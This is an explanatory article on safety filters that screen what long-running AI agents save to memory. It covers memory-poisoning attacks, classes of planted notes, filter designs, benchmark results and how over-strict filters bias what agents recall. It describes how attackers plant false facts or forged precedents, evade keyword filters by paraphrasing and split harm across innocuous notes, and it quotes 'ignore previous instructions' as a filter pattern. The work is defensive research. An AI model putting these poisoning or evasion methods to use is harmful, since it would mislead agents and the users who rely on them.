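# How safety filters on memory writes change what long-running AI agents remember

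## What does it mean to filter an agent's memory as it is written?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as answering email, searching the web or editing files. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so an agent that works on a job for weeks or months needs a memory store, an external database or set of files where it saves notes to look up later. Many systems filter each note before saving it, and the filter can refuse the note, mark it as a suspected attack or remove part of it. Builders added these filters because attackers can plant false or harmful text in the store that misleads the agent long afterwards, which security researchers call memory poisoning. But the filters also act on legitimate notes, and when they refuse one, the agent can't look it up later.

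### From conversation to stored note

Memory software mostly saves short notes rather than transcripts. According to its documentation, Mem0, a memory service for developers, turns the message "I prefer aisle seats" into the note "User prefers aisle seats", and "Let's use Postgres for this project" into "Project decision: use Postgres". A language model extracts these notes. It looks up related notes in the store and picks preferences, decisions and plans out of the new messages, and the software drops whatever duplicates an existing note. Each remaining note is a candidate memory, which the software proposes to save.

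The software then computes an embedding for the note, which is a long list of numbers that represents the note's meaning. A trained model produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow, with similar lists pointing in nearly the same direction. When a new question comes in, the software embeds it too, finds the closest stored notes (the nearest ten, say) and adds them to the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers.

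Looking things up in this way is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches relevant passages from an outside collection and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The original version fetched passages from Wikipedia, according to *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026). The survey distinguishes memory from this technique by the decisions that memory adds about what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. An agent with a memory store writes the collection it searches, rather than relying on editors like Wikipedia's, and it draws partly on sources that nobody has vetted.

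Suppose an agent handles a small firm's invoices. In March the owner tells it, "Ignore invoices from Martin Hale, we closed his account." The extraction step proposes the note "Martin Hale's account is closed; ignore his invoices." In June a new invoice from Hale arrives, and the bookkeeper asks the agent whether to pay it. If the note is in the store, retrieval brings it into the context because it is similar to the question, and the model can advise against paying. A write filter screens the proposed note in March, before it reaches the store.

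### How a write filter decides

Write filters intervene in three ways. Moderation refuses a candidate note because of its subject or wording. An injection detector attaches an injection flag to text that seems to contain instructions planted to steer the agent. Redaction saves the note but removes or replaces part of it. If a placeholder replaced "Martin Hale", the store would hold advice to ignore someone's invoices without identifying the person.

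Detecting suspicious content and acting on it are separate steps, so the same finding can lead to different outcomes. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool from OWASP, a software-security foundation, that keeps the steps explicitly separate. Its detectors look for injection markers, leaked secrets, personal data and abnormal sizes, and a configuration file maps each finding to one of four actions: allow, redact, quarantine or block. Quarantine keeps a suspect note out of the active store but lets someone review or restore it. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a different arrangement in its 365 Copilot assistant. Injection classifiers inspect content and strip the malicious part before the system writes anything, much like redaction.

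*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) compares three simple write filters. The first blocks any message that matches one of eight text patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions". The second is a provenance rule, which checks where a text came from and blocks everything that did not originate with the user. The third sends each message to a language model, which labels it SUSPICIOUS or BENIGN. Microsoft's classifiers are a fourth method, in which a model learns to make this distinction from labelled examples. Bhowmik's filters act on the whole message before extraction, so nothing is extracted from a blocked message. Other write filters judge the extracted note.

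The owner's remark about Martin Hale would pass the eight-pattern filter if all the filter's patterns are as specific as that example. It would also pass the provenance rule, because the owner is the user. If the owner had put the same sentence in an email that the agent read through a tool, the provenance rule would have blocked it. These conclusions follow from the rules as Bhowmik states them; nobody has run the sentence through the filters.

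### A cheap filter and a written policy

SENTINEL is a filter built almost entirely from such rules. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, designed it against a particular trick, in which an attacker plants forged records of the agent's own reasoning, for instance a log entry claiming that an earlier step had already validated a batch of patient data. It has five layers:

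1. A keyword filter refuses notes with words such as "bypass", "skip" or "ignore".
2. A labelling step gives each note a taint value according to its declared source: 0.0 for the system or the agent itself, 0.4 for tools and other external sources, 1.0 for an unknown source.
3. A threshold refuses notes whose taint is too high.
4. A second list of patterns, combined with a risk score computed from the taint, catches some of what is left.
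5. The Reasoning Guard examines notes that read like records of past reasoning.

The fifth layer provides most of the protection against forged records. It checks for five signals: an external source claiming to report the agent's own decisions, a claim of more earlier runs than the store contains, a high density of stock phrases such as "established pattern", implausible perfection ("100% success" over many runs), and an opening that follows a template. The guard scores each signal from 0 to 1, gives each a weight of one fifth, and refuses a note whose total exceeds 0.5, so a refusal requires at least three signals. The current implementation applies the keyword filter and the Reasoning Guard when a note is saved.

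All this takes less than a millisecond per write because it doesn't use a language model. However, an attacker who knows the patterns can evade them by paraphrasing. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 benign reasoning traces, 26 of them curated by hand and 300 captured from agents with clean memories. But those traces are agents' records of their own work, and users talk differently. Martin Hale's former client said "ignore", and a keyword layer that works as described would reject the note for that word alone.

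A filter can instead apply written criteria, as an admissions committee might. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, propose a memory-saving policy for personal assistants in three grades of strictness. In the loosest, a language model answers yes or no to whether the note will be useful. In the middle grade the model only fills in a form, scoring the note from 0 to 1 on four fields: how identifiable and close its origin is (o), how reliable the information seems (r), what type of note it is (t, from 0 for a plain fact to 1 for an instruction) and how useful it will be (u). Fixed formulas then decide:

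- usefulness U = 0.6 × u + 0.4 × r
- vulnerability V = t × (1 − o)

The policy saves the note only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

The owner's remark is an instruction (t = 1), but it comes from the user (o = 1), so V is 0 and does not count against it. The same instruction in an email from an untrusted outsider (o = 0.2) gives V = 0.8, and the policy refuses it however useful it looks. But if the judge classes the outsider's sentence as a "workflow" (t = 0.7) instead of an instruction, V falls to 0.56 and the note can pass. If the judge rates a wholly reliable note as having no future use, U is exactly 0.4, which is not enough, so the policy discards the note even though it is true and harmless. These outcomes follow from the published formulas and are not experimental results. Torres and colleagues say they chose the weights by intuition.

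The strictest grade of filter replaces the form with a checklist of seven items, including potential for harm, sensitivity, contradiction with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. The filter refuses any note that scores poorly on potential harm. Otherwise, it uses a weighted average of the scores to decide, and a second model then checks for signs that the note has manipulated the first model.

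### Safety filters and ordinary selection

The usefulness score in that policy mixes safety filtering with ordinary memory upkeep, and the two are worth keeping apart. Every memory system leaves material out for reasons unrelated to safety. Extraction skips small talk, and deduplication drops repeats. Han and colleagues list compression, forgetting and decay over time as ordinary upkeep, without which a long-running store fills with noise and retrieval gets worse. A note can be missing in June because the extraction model classified it as trivial in March, with no safety filter involved.

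In practice, filtering for safety and filtering for usefulness overlap. Mem0's *Custom Instructions* lets a developer tell the extraction model, in plain language, to skip irrelevant chatter and to leave out passwords or personal identifiers. If a note is missing, the developer can't tell from the store which half of the instruction was responsible. A filter for usefulness can also block attacks. Torres and colleagues tested an earlier admission system, A-MAC, that scores notes for utility alone, and it rejected some attack emails because they looked useless. Attributing a loss to a safety filter therefore requires changing only the filter while holding extraction, storage and retrieval fixed, as Bhowmik did in his comparison.

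### Why the moment of writing matters

A system can also check memory later. A read filter examines stored notes when the agent retrieves them, and an action-time check examines a proposed step, such as a payment, just before the agent takes it. Bhowmik's read filter has a language model label each of the ten retrieved notes TRUST or DROP, and it leaves the store unchanged. If it wrongly drops the note about Martin Hale, the bookkeeper gets a worse answer. The note stays in the store for later questions, though the filter may well drop it again. A write filter checks each note only once, so a mistake applies to every later question.

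A write filter also judges each note before anyone knows what those questions will be. The retrieval screen that Torres and colleagues pair with their saving policy compares each note with the current request, but a write filter has no such request to use. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how attackers can exploit this. In one example, an attacker mentions on separate occasions that there are two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and that it has a particular address. Each remark looks plausible alone, and the harm appears only when the agent retrieves all three together and sends its work to the attacker's server. A write filter has to let such remarks in or else block benign information of the same kind, which Gao and colleagues call a structural blind spot. Their tests concern hostile notes, but we can infer that the same problem affects honest ones.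 In March, nothing about the owner's remark shows that a payment in June will depend on it.

Filtering a note as it is written has one advantage. Bhowmik points out that a write filter can examine the whole message and who sent it, whereas his read filter had only a short extracted string, without its source or the question. But the write filter has the least evidence about what the note will be used for.

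Action-time checks accept that the store may contain doubtful text and limit what that text can make the agent do. *Memory security best practices*, from Zep, another memory vendor, states that "Memory is evidence for a decision." It is not permission to act, and the application must decide separately whether a proposed action may run. Anthropic took a similar approach when it repaired its coding agent, Claude Code. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) recounts how Cisco researchers planted instructions in the agent's persistent memory through an ordinary software installation. Anthropic's fix removed user memories from the system prompt, the part of the context to which the model gives the most authority. As described, the fix reduced what a stored note could do but did not stop any note from being stored.

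If a filter refuses a note without leaving any record, the agent has no note to retrieve and usually nothing in its context to show that one once existed. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* explains that its service returns an empty answer when no memory matches a query. That answer would be the same whether the subject never came up or a filter refused the only note about it. Where the software always returns the ten nearest notes, as in Bhowmik's set-up, the next nearest note takes the refused note's place, so the agent doesn't get even an empty answer. Both points are inferences from how the systems work. A designer can preserve evidence of the refusal with a tombstone, a marker that records that a note was refused but not what it contained.

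Information removed by a filter may still be retrievable, depending on where the filter runs. Cloudflare's service stores the raw messages beside the extracted notes and searches both, so a filter that acted only on the notes would leave the owner's original words searchable. A filter that ran before the raw messages were stored would remove those words too.

### What current guidance asks of builders

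AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends that earlier position. Its *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* begins its advice with "Every write into agent memory is a trust decision." It names four routes into memory: user input, tool output, messages from other agents, and consolidation, in which the software merges or summarises older records into new ones. Builders should validate all four, since checking only user input leaves the other three open. AWS recommends three layers of checks. A format check rejects wrong types and over-long text, a content check looks for injection attempts, forbidden topics and policy violations, and a contextual check tests whether the input fits the task. The content check should run before an event enters even short-term storage and again before consolidation. Amazon's own memory service also filters personal data out of long-term records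 by default.

AWS advises blocking and logging clearly harmful inputs, and sending ambiguous ones to a quarantine queue for human review, with a record of the agent, session, time and source. Microsoft's *Manage agentic memory safety* also tells organisations to block harmful data before it is written to memory, and adds a second screen for injected instructions when memories are retrieved.

Researchers have studied the checking step less than the guidance might suggest. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent agents, found that 269 dealt with retrieving memories and 200 with writing them, but only 87 with validating what the agent wrote. Some sources recognise that filters can also block honest notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) observes that defences can discard legitimate memories and that aggressive filtering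 makes useful ones unavailable. It proposes that evaluations report separately how many legitimate writes a system accepts. AWS warns in a companion page that vaguely worded forbidden topics catch legitimate content.

AWS recommends counting every pass, block and quarantine, and setting an alarm for elevated rejection rates, because it considers a rise a sign that something may be wrong. This monitoring would show no rise if a filter had refused the same kind of harmless note at the same rate since its first day.

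## What do write filters protect against, and how well do they work?

Operators accept that write filters lose some legitimate notes because a single planted note can mislead an agent for as long as it stays in the store. Prompt injection that doesn't reach memory, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, works only while the text is in the model's context, so the attack ends with the session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write. The agent then retrieves the text in later sessions and treats it as its own knowledge, without further action by the attacker.

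### Why a planted note is worse than a planted prompt

Ordinary retrieval doesn't correct this because, as Bhowmik observes, it ranks notes by similarity without checking whether they can be trusted. A convincing forgery can therefore rank as high as a genuine note. If someone slipped "Martin Hale's account has reopened" into the invoice agent's store, the agent would retrieve that note in June alongside the owner's real one, and again with every later invoice from Hale.

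Dash and colleagues measured this persistence with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks. They gave two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, ordinary tasks, such as reading a file or an email, that exposed them to hostile text. They then checked whether the agent had saved the text to memory, and asked a related question in a new session to see whether the saved text influenced the answer. OpenClaw saved the hostile text in 34.25% of cases and Hermes in 66.67%. Once saved, it changed later behaviour in 17.40% of cases for OpenClaw and 64.70% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives the share of attacks that affected a later session, about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

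Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to design. Hermes saves more freely and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes's features help an agent on long jobs but also make it easier to poison. The experiment used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and for email and web tasks it supplied the hostile text in a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it. The rates in a real deployment could therefore differ.

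There is also a case for putting the defence in the memory system rather than in the agent. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) argues that stored information outlives the agent that saved it, and that several agents may share one store. If each agent had to protect itself, all of them would be only as safe as the least careful one. An agent in the middle of a task is also a poor judge, because it will use whatever helps it finish and can be manipulated by what it reads. These arguments would also support a read filter, but a write filter that correctly refuses a planted note protects every later session and every agent that shares the store.

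### What attackers plant

Dash and colleagues sort the attacks into six classes:

- **Explicit commands** tell the agent outright to remember something.
- **Conditional commands** take effect when the user gives some ordinary reply.
- **Repetition** makes a claim look important, so that it survives when the software summarises a session.
- **False facts** read like ordinary information and contain no command.
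- **False precedents** are forged records of past tasks that went well.
- **Poisoned procedures** contain a harmful step that the agent saves as part of a reusable skill.

The first three have detectable patterns in their text, while the last three mostly look like legitimate content. This difference matters because many write filters are injection detectors, which look for commands. Dash and colleagues ran four such detectors on the incoming material. The best, PromptArmor, which screens inputs with a large language model, caught 67.67% of attacks and flagged 1.00% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.44% of the attacks with detectable patterns but only 42.50% of the others. A smaller detector, PIGuard, caught 38.33% of all attacks. Retraining it on memory attacks raised that to 47.67%, but the share of harmless inputs it flagged rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. Adapting PromptArmor in the same way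 made it slightly worse, which suggests that a lack of suitable training examples isn't the main problem. All four detectors read raw input, so these results are only indirect evidence about filters that check the extracted note.

Filters that do judge the extracted note face the same difficulty. *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark, applies three of them to candidate memories: a list of patterns, a model that admits or refuses each note, and a sanitiser that keeps, rejects or cleans it. None of the three receives any hint that a note belongs to an attack. If the note is a plausible but invented observation, they can judge it by little except its plausibility.

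### How much the filters stop

Gao and colleagues tested a wide range of write filters on MemPoison, their set of 1,227 hand-checked cases. Each case has some harmless background notes, one or more planted notes, and a later question with two possible answers, the correct one and the one the attacker wants. The cases come in three levels of difficulty. In 353, a single false note causes the harm. In 253, the harm is spread over several notes, as in the earlier example of the deployment environments. In the remaining 621, a note stays dormant until a particular situation arises, such as a rule about who receives the month-end financial report.

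Gao and colleagues ran every case on ten models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, with three kinds of memory store. They asked each question once with only the background notes in the store (the clean run) and once after the planted notes had gone through the saving process (the poisoned run). Undefended agents answered correctly in 94.40% of the clean runs and gave the attacker's answer in 62.55% of the poisoned runs. More capable models did no better. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer most often (66.87%) and the older GPT-4o least often (54.67%).

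A program scored the answers by their word overlap with the two targets. When Gao and colleagues checked it against two human annotators on a sample of 800 answers, it agreed with them almost perfectly on the clear cases. But it counted 63 answers as corrupted when both annotators found them ambiguous, so the corruption rates may be somewhat too high.

The stores in the main experiment were small, so a planted note competed with few others. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Mem0 and on MemGPT, another memory system, with up to 500 unrelated notes in the store. Corruption fell as the store grew, but at 500 notes it was still between 38.61% and 44.42%, and correct answers on clean runs had fallen too. Mem0's corruption was lower, at about 21%, when it searched by embeddings alone instead of also matching words.

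For the filters with an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues set it on a separate collection of harmless notes, aiming to keep 85% of them and accepting the loss of the rest. The table shows selected results, in per cent.

| Defence | Attacker's answer, all cases | Single false note | Several notes together | Later trigger | Correct answers, clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55 | 45.37 | 51.73 | 76.72 | 94.40 |
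| Consistency check | 20.09 | 4.77 | 22.54 | 27.80 | 93.71 |
| Language model as judge | 17.84 | 12.11 | 22.42 | 19.23 | 93.81 |
| Combined defence | 10.7 | 3.94 | 11.64 | 14.16 | 93.77 |
| Plain perplexity filter | 58.64 | 50.49 | 45.18 | 68.75 | 61.28 |

The consistency check compares each candidate memory with the trusted notes already in the store and computes a risk:

risk = 0.45 × a + 0.35 × s + 0.20 × u

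Here a is the overlap in wording between the new note and a trusted one, s marks a mismatch in details such as web or email addresses, and u marks words of change such as "replace" or "switch". The filter rejects the note if its risk exceeds 0.58 against any trusted note. A false note that the company's system has switched to a new web address would score 0.55 from the mismatch and the word "switched" alone, and a 7% overlap with the trusted note would put it over the limit. The score would be the same if the system really had moved. The note about Martin Hale has no address and no word of change, so its risk can't exceed 0.45 and it would pass. These scores are calculated from the published formula, and Gao and colleagues did not test these notes.

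The combined defence also includes a novelty filter, which rejects notes with too many unfamiliar words or addresses. When notes are retrieved, the defence multiplies each note's relevance by a weight for its source, for instance 0.7 for the user, 0.4 for a tool and 0.3 for another agent. Because this weighting happens at retrieval, the 10.7% can't be attributed to write filters alone.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It makes a poor filter because legitimate technical notes are full of odd strings such as addresses and code, while planted notes tend to be fluent. A filter using perplexity alone stopped hardly any attacks and lowered the agents' clean accuracy by 33 percentage points. A version that also weighed novelty and source restored clean accuracy to 93.15%, with corruption at 30.47%.

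### What the clean scores measure

The combined defence lowers clean accuracy only from 94.40% to 93.77%, but the experiment could hardly have shown a larger loss. The clean runs saved only background notes, which the consistency check and the novelty filter accept without screening because they need a trusted starting point for their comparisons. Neither filter could have rejected a harmless note in these runs, so we can learn almost nothing from their scores about how they handle honest new information.

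The language model judge had no such exemption, so its 93.81% is better evidence. Clean accuracy fell by only about half a point, less than one might expect from a filter that aims to keep 85% of clean notes. The questions may not have depended on the notes it refused, or it may have refused fewer notes in the benchmark than in the calibration set. Clean accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures correct answers, not how many notes the filter kept.

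Gao and colleagues ran one test that depends on new information, with a control that refuses every candidate memory. They removed a necessary fact from the background notes and supplied it later as a legitimate update. The control blocked every attack, and agents gave the attacker's answer in only 3.70% of cases. Since the store held no planted notes, these were presumably coincidences or scoring errors. But after the legitimate update, the agents answered correctly only 2.20% of the time. A filter can therefore score very well on security by making the memory useless, and the ordinary clean runs might not reveal it. The 3.70% is also a rough floor for the other results. Against single false notes, agents with the combined defence gave the attacker's answer in 3.94% of cases, about the same as when nothing was saved.

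### Harm that no single note contains

The filters did much less well against the other two kinds of attack. The consistency check cut corruption from single false notes to about a tenth of its undefended level, but it left more than a third of the corruption from dormant notes and over two fifths of the corruption from harm spread over several notes. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the structural blind spot described earlier, since a write filter can't take later notes or questions into account.

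To confirm that the planted notes caused the wrong answers, Gao and colleagues took cases in which planted notes had got past the defences and into the model's context, removed those notes, and asked the same question again with everything else unchanged. Corruption fell from 37.39% to 1.06% for single false notes, from 86.22% to 1.82% for notes that work together, and from 53.92% to 2.99% for dormant ones. The researchers also deleted the planted notes from the store and repeated the search, so that other notes could take their place, and over 90% of the corrupted answers became correct. This is strong evidence that one or two notes can decide an answer. The tests removed only planted notes, but it is reasonable to infer that losing an honest note could matter as much.

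The removal test also shows that in the combined attacks, neither planted note achieves much without the other. Gao and colleagues scored how closely each answer resembled the attacker's. Removing both notes in a pair lowered this score by 0.478 on average. Removing them one at a time produced drops that total 0.654, calculated from the interaction figure they report. Removing one note therefore had, on average, about two thirds of the effect of removing both. A filter that stopped just one note would weaken the attack considerably, but each note looks like an ordinary remark.

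Source weighting at retrieval has an advantage against notes that work together. Used alone, it reduced the corruption they caused from 51.73% to 17.04%, although it barely affected the other two kinds of corruption. The agents in this experiment retrieved only three notes per question, so ranking one planted note lower was probably enough to keep them from retrieving the whole set.

Dormant notes are hard to catch because a write filter screens them in an ordinary context, where they influence the answer less than when their trigger is present. Their influence was 0.414 on the same scale with the trigger present, 0.242 more than in an ordinary context. Across the write-time defences, 47.16% of the dormant attacks got into the store, were retrieved and pushed the answer towards the attacker's.

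### A language model with a written policy

Goel and colleagues tested a more flexible filter, in which a language model checks each incoming note against a written policy and blocks suspected poison. They ran 360 attacks from MPBench, 60 from each class, on a prototype memory system called MilaMem. The agent resisted the planted note in 40.00% of cases without a filter, 85.00% with the write filter, 82.22% with a read filter, and 88.61% with both.

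The lowest reported resistance to any class of attack also rose, from 25.00% without the write filter (for conditional commands) to 68.33% with it (for poisoned procedures). In the tests of poisoned procedures, though, the question repeated the harmful directive, so the agent could have followed it without consulting its memory. Across the other classes, the write filter raised average resistance from 42.00% to 88.33%.

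The filter did especially well on false facts, raising resistance from 55.00% to 96.67%. Injection detectors had struggled with this kind of material. A policy written for memory may suit the task better than a search for commands, but Goel and colleagues developed their policies using examples from the benchmark, so new attacks could well get past them more often. They also gave the filter each hostile note directly and didn't test whether an agent would have extracted it from what it read. The most important limitation for the question of lost notes is that the test contained no harmless notes, so a filter that refused everything would probably have scored even higher.

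### Slanted opinions

Material can mislead an agent without containing a command or a false statement. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) studied agents that summarise social media threads and save some of the comments. Attackers can post slanted opinions for these agents to find. An injection detector based on a language model flagged all 7,000 comments that carried explicit instructions to the agent, but only 7 of those that just expressed opinions.

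Seo and colleagues therefore propose a memory boundary filter that detects slant instead of commands. Whenever the agent creates or changes a memory, GPT-4.1 checks whether it contains one-sided content that could influence the user's decisions. The filter caught 82.1% of the planted comments. Its detection rate was highest for comments about public figures (98.4%) and celebrity rumours (91.4%), and lowest for advertising (69.3%) and politics (63.0%).

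The filter also wrongly flagged 56 of 1,000 harmless comments (5.6%). But Seo and colleagues chose neutral comments for this test, which should be the easiest to tell apart from slanted ones. Sincere opinions, such as which candidate a user supports or which brand she trusts, are also one-sided, which is the property the filter looks for. The false rejection rate for these opinions is probably higher, perhaps much higher, but the experiment didn't measure it. A wrong flag stops the agent from recalling the comment in a later session, though Seo and colleagues note that the user can still see the original.

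Seo and colleagues also ran a test with no planted content. They collected 30 Reddit threads in each of four subject areas, had an agent save a summary of the comments, and then asked it about the topic. The answers leaned in the direction under study 45.0% of the time with an empty memory, 55.0% with a summary of all the comments, and 73.3% with a summary of only one side's comments. All the comments were genuine, so choosing which ones to keep was enough to shift the answers. The experimenters chose them deliberately. A write filter that refused one side's comments more often than the other's could produce the same kind of shift by accident, though the study did not test this.

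## How does a refused memory bias what the agent recalls later?

A write filter that refuses harmless notes on some subjects more often than on others creates selection bias, a systematic difference between what the store contains and what the agent came across. The filter's effect on the store can be calculated, but finding out how a model uses the remaining notes takes experiments. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which information was missing for reasons other than safety.

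### How uneven refusals change the store

Suppose we sort an agent's harmless candidate memories by topic. Let p be a topic's share of the candidates and f its flag probability, the chance that the filter refuses a harmless note on that topic. Let F be the refusal rate over all the candidates together. After filtering, the topic's share of the store is, on average,

share = p × (1 − f) / (1 − F)

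A topic's share shrinks only if the filter refuses that topic more often than average (f > F). If f equals F, the share stays at p. If f is far above F, the topic becomes a topic blind spot.

Suppose a personal assistant proposes 1,000 harmless notes, 50 of them about the user's medication. The filter refuses 20% of the medication notes and 0.5% of the rest. These rates are invented for illustration.

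| | Medication | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate notes | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Refused, on average | 10 | 4.75 | 14.75 |
| Saved, on average | 40 | 945.25 | 985.25 |
| Share of candidates | 5.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Share of the store | 4.1% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Chance that the store has one particular note | 80% | 99.5% | |
| Chance that it has all of three particular notes | 51% | 98.5% | |

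The user may ask whether she can take ibuprofen for her back, and a good answer may depend on which drugs she takes, how she once reacted to a painkiller and what her doctor advised. If the refusals are independent, the chance that all three notes are in the store is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, compared with 98.5% for three notes on any other subject. This gap would be hard for an operator to spot, because the overall refusal rate would be only about 1.5% and medication's share of the store would dip slightly at most.

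Better retrieval can't recover a note that isn't in storage. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) classified 319 failures of an agent that had limited storage space and used the question to choose among its stored notes. In every one, the agent had already discarded the note it needed. The agent discarded notes to save space, but a note that a filter refuses is just as unavailable.

Related measurements show that an overall rate can hide a change in a subgroup. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested a write-time check of whether the conversation supports a proposed note. When the checking model, Qwen, saw only the passages that the note cited, it kept 82.1% of the valid notes with incomplete citations. When it could read more of the conversation, it kept 93.8% of them, but its retention of all valid notes barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.1%.

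The number of refusals is also a poor guide to how much information the agent loses. Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, compared two filters at Meta that each discarded nearly a fifth of candidate notes because the extraction model had low confidence in them. One applied the same threshold to every note, and the store's coverage of important source facts fell from about 85% to 70%. The other applied a threshold only to notes about the user's values and beliefs, which the source supported less often, and coverage fell only to 83%. The users were synthetic and the coverage figures are estimates, but the gap is large. Owolabi and colleagues warn that a badly set threshold for one category could systematically drop legitimate content from that category.

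### Why repeating a fact may not help

When people repeat themselves, the repetition can protect important facts if the filter refuses each mention independently. For example, if a user mentioned a medication fact three times and the filter refused each mention independently with probability 20%, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8%.

But filters usually refuse a note because of something in it, and later notes about the same fact are likely to contain it too. A user who takes oxycodone will probably name it whenever she talks about her prescription. Suppose that 15% of medication facts contain a term the filter always refuses, and that the rest of the 20% refusal rate is due to chance. The agent then loses 20% of the facts mentioned once and still loses about 15% of those mentioned three times. Rewording helps only if it avoids the trigger, which is difficult when the trigger is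 the subject itself.

A pattern filter gives identical text the same verdict every time, while a language model's verdict can vary, though perhaps not by much. When Owolabi and colleagues had a model judge identical notes again, it changed 4.71% of its verdicts. The model was judging whether the source supported the notes, so this is only indirect evidence about safety filters.

Shared triggers also make losses more extreme. If all three notes in the ibuprofen example name the same drug, and the name alone decides whether the filter refuses them, the store has all three 80% of the time and none of them 20% of the time. If the filter refused each note independently at the same rate, the store would have none of them 0.8% of the time and one or two of them 48% of the time. This matters because the experiments below suggest that a model may respond quite differently to a partial record than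 to an empty one.

### Missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that made data missing without distorting her conclusions. Roughly, once she accounts for the observed data, the chance that a value is missing must not depend on the value itself. Some kinds of inference need further conditions.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook introduction to Rubin's theory, uses a weighing scale to explain three ways data can go missing. If the batteries run out, the lost readings are missing completely at random, because every object had the same chance of going unrecorded. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, the readings are missing at random, as long as we know the surface type and the chance of failure is equal within each type. If the scale fails more often with heavy objects, the readings are missing not at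 random, and the average of the recorded weights will be too low.

A filter that refused notes purely by chance would leave the agent with fewer notes, but it wouldn't systematically favor any topic. A filter that refuses a fifth of medication notes, whatever else they contain, leaves medication underrepresented in the agent's memory. If someone recorded the topic of each refused note, the operator could recover the original proportions by counting every surviving medication note as 1.25 notes. This would correct a statistic, such as how often the user talks about her health, but it wouldn't recover the name of a drug that appeared only in a refused note.

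A filter can also react to what a note says within its topic. Suppose that 10 of the 50 medication notes report side effects, and that the filter refuses 8 of those and 2 of the other 40. It has still refused 20% of medication notes, and medication still makes up 4.1% of the store. But side effects now appear in 2 of 40 notes (5%) instead of 10 of 50 (20%). If a doctor asks how the patient is tolerating her treatment, the agent will give too favourable an answer. Weighting each remaining medication note by 1.25 to make up for the refused ones doesn't help, because side effects still account for 5% of the total.

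An analyst can ignore missing data when Rubin's conditions are met, but an agent with no record of the refusals ignores the missing memories whether or not those conditions are met.

### Outcomes that only admitted notes reveal

It is also hard to learn from experience that a filter is refusing the wrong notes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Released defendants aren't a random sample, so their record is a poor guide to how the others would have behaved.

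Similarly, an operator can see whether a note proved useful or harmful only if the filter saved it. In the medication example, she could examine all 985 saved notes and find every attack that got through, but she would learn nothing about the 15 harmless notes the filter refused. If she adjusts the filter using saved notes alone, she will see reasons to make it stricter and none to relax it. D'Amour (2025) describes the general problem in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*: evaluators collect their data under the decision system they want to improve.

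The standard remedy for selection bias is to give more weight to the cases that resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that such corrections often fail when a decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes are observed, even if the analyst knows everything the decision-maker knew. The same could happen with a memory filter. If it refuses every note that names oxycodone, the store has no such notes to give more weight to.

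*The Selective Labels Problem* addresses this by using differences in how strict decision-makers are. Some judges release more people than others, so their cases show what happens to defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained. An operator could likewise run a looser filter on the same notes and look at what only that filter admits. An operator who keeps the refused text in quarantine can also read it and test whether it would have changed an answer, whereas a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

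### What the model does with a gap

Suppose a doctor halves a user's dose of blood thinner in May, and the filter refuses the assistant's note of the change. In June the user asks the assistant to order a refill. The assistant can abstain by saying that it doesn't know her current dose. It can substitute the most closely related note still in memory, which gives the dose from March. Or it can fall back on general knowledge and assume a typical dose. Abstaining causes her a little trouble because the assistant has to ask for the dose, but either of the other responses may get her the wrong tablets.

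Models abstain most reliably when the memory store contains nothing similar to the question. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026), a system that retrieved notes abstained on 99% of questions about subjects absent from the user's history. Its prompt told the model to decline if the retrieved notes weren't relevant, and the low similarity scores made irrelevant notes easy to recognise. If a filter refuses one of five medication notes, the other four will still look relevant to almost any question about medication, so we can infer that the model will abstain less reliably when asked about the missing one.

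The designer's instructions also affect how the agent answers when a note is missing. In *Drawing on Memory* (2026), an agent that finds nothing must say "I don't have that information stored," which remains true even if a filter refused the note. Under the answer prompt in *Recall What Is Missing* (2026), the model must instead give the best answer it can from what is available, and must not say that something was "not mentioned" if any memory contains relevant information. It also must not invent names or dates, which guards against some kinds of fallback. But if a filter has removed the May note, the prompt encourages the model to answer with the dose from March.

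Substitution is especially risky when the missing note cancels an earlier one. *Knowing the Store* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans a Saturday hike and then calls it off. An agent that retrieves the plan but misses the cancellation will answer as if the hike were still on. In that example the cancellation is in the store and the agent fails to retrieve it, but the agent would make the same mistake if a filter had refused to save the cancellation.

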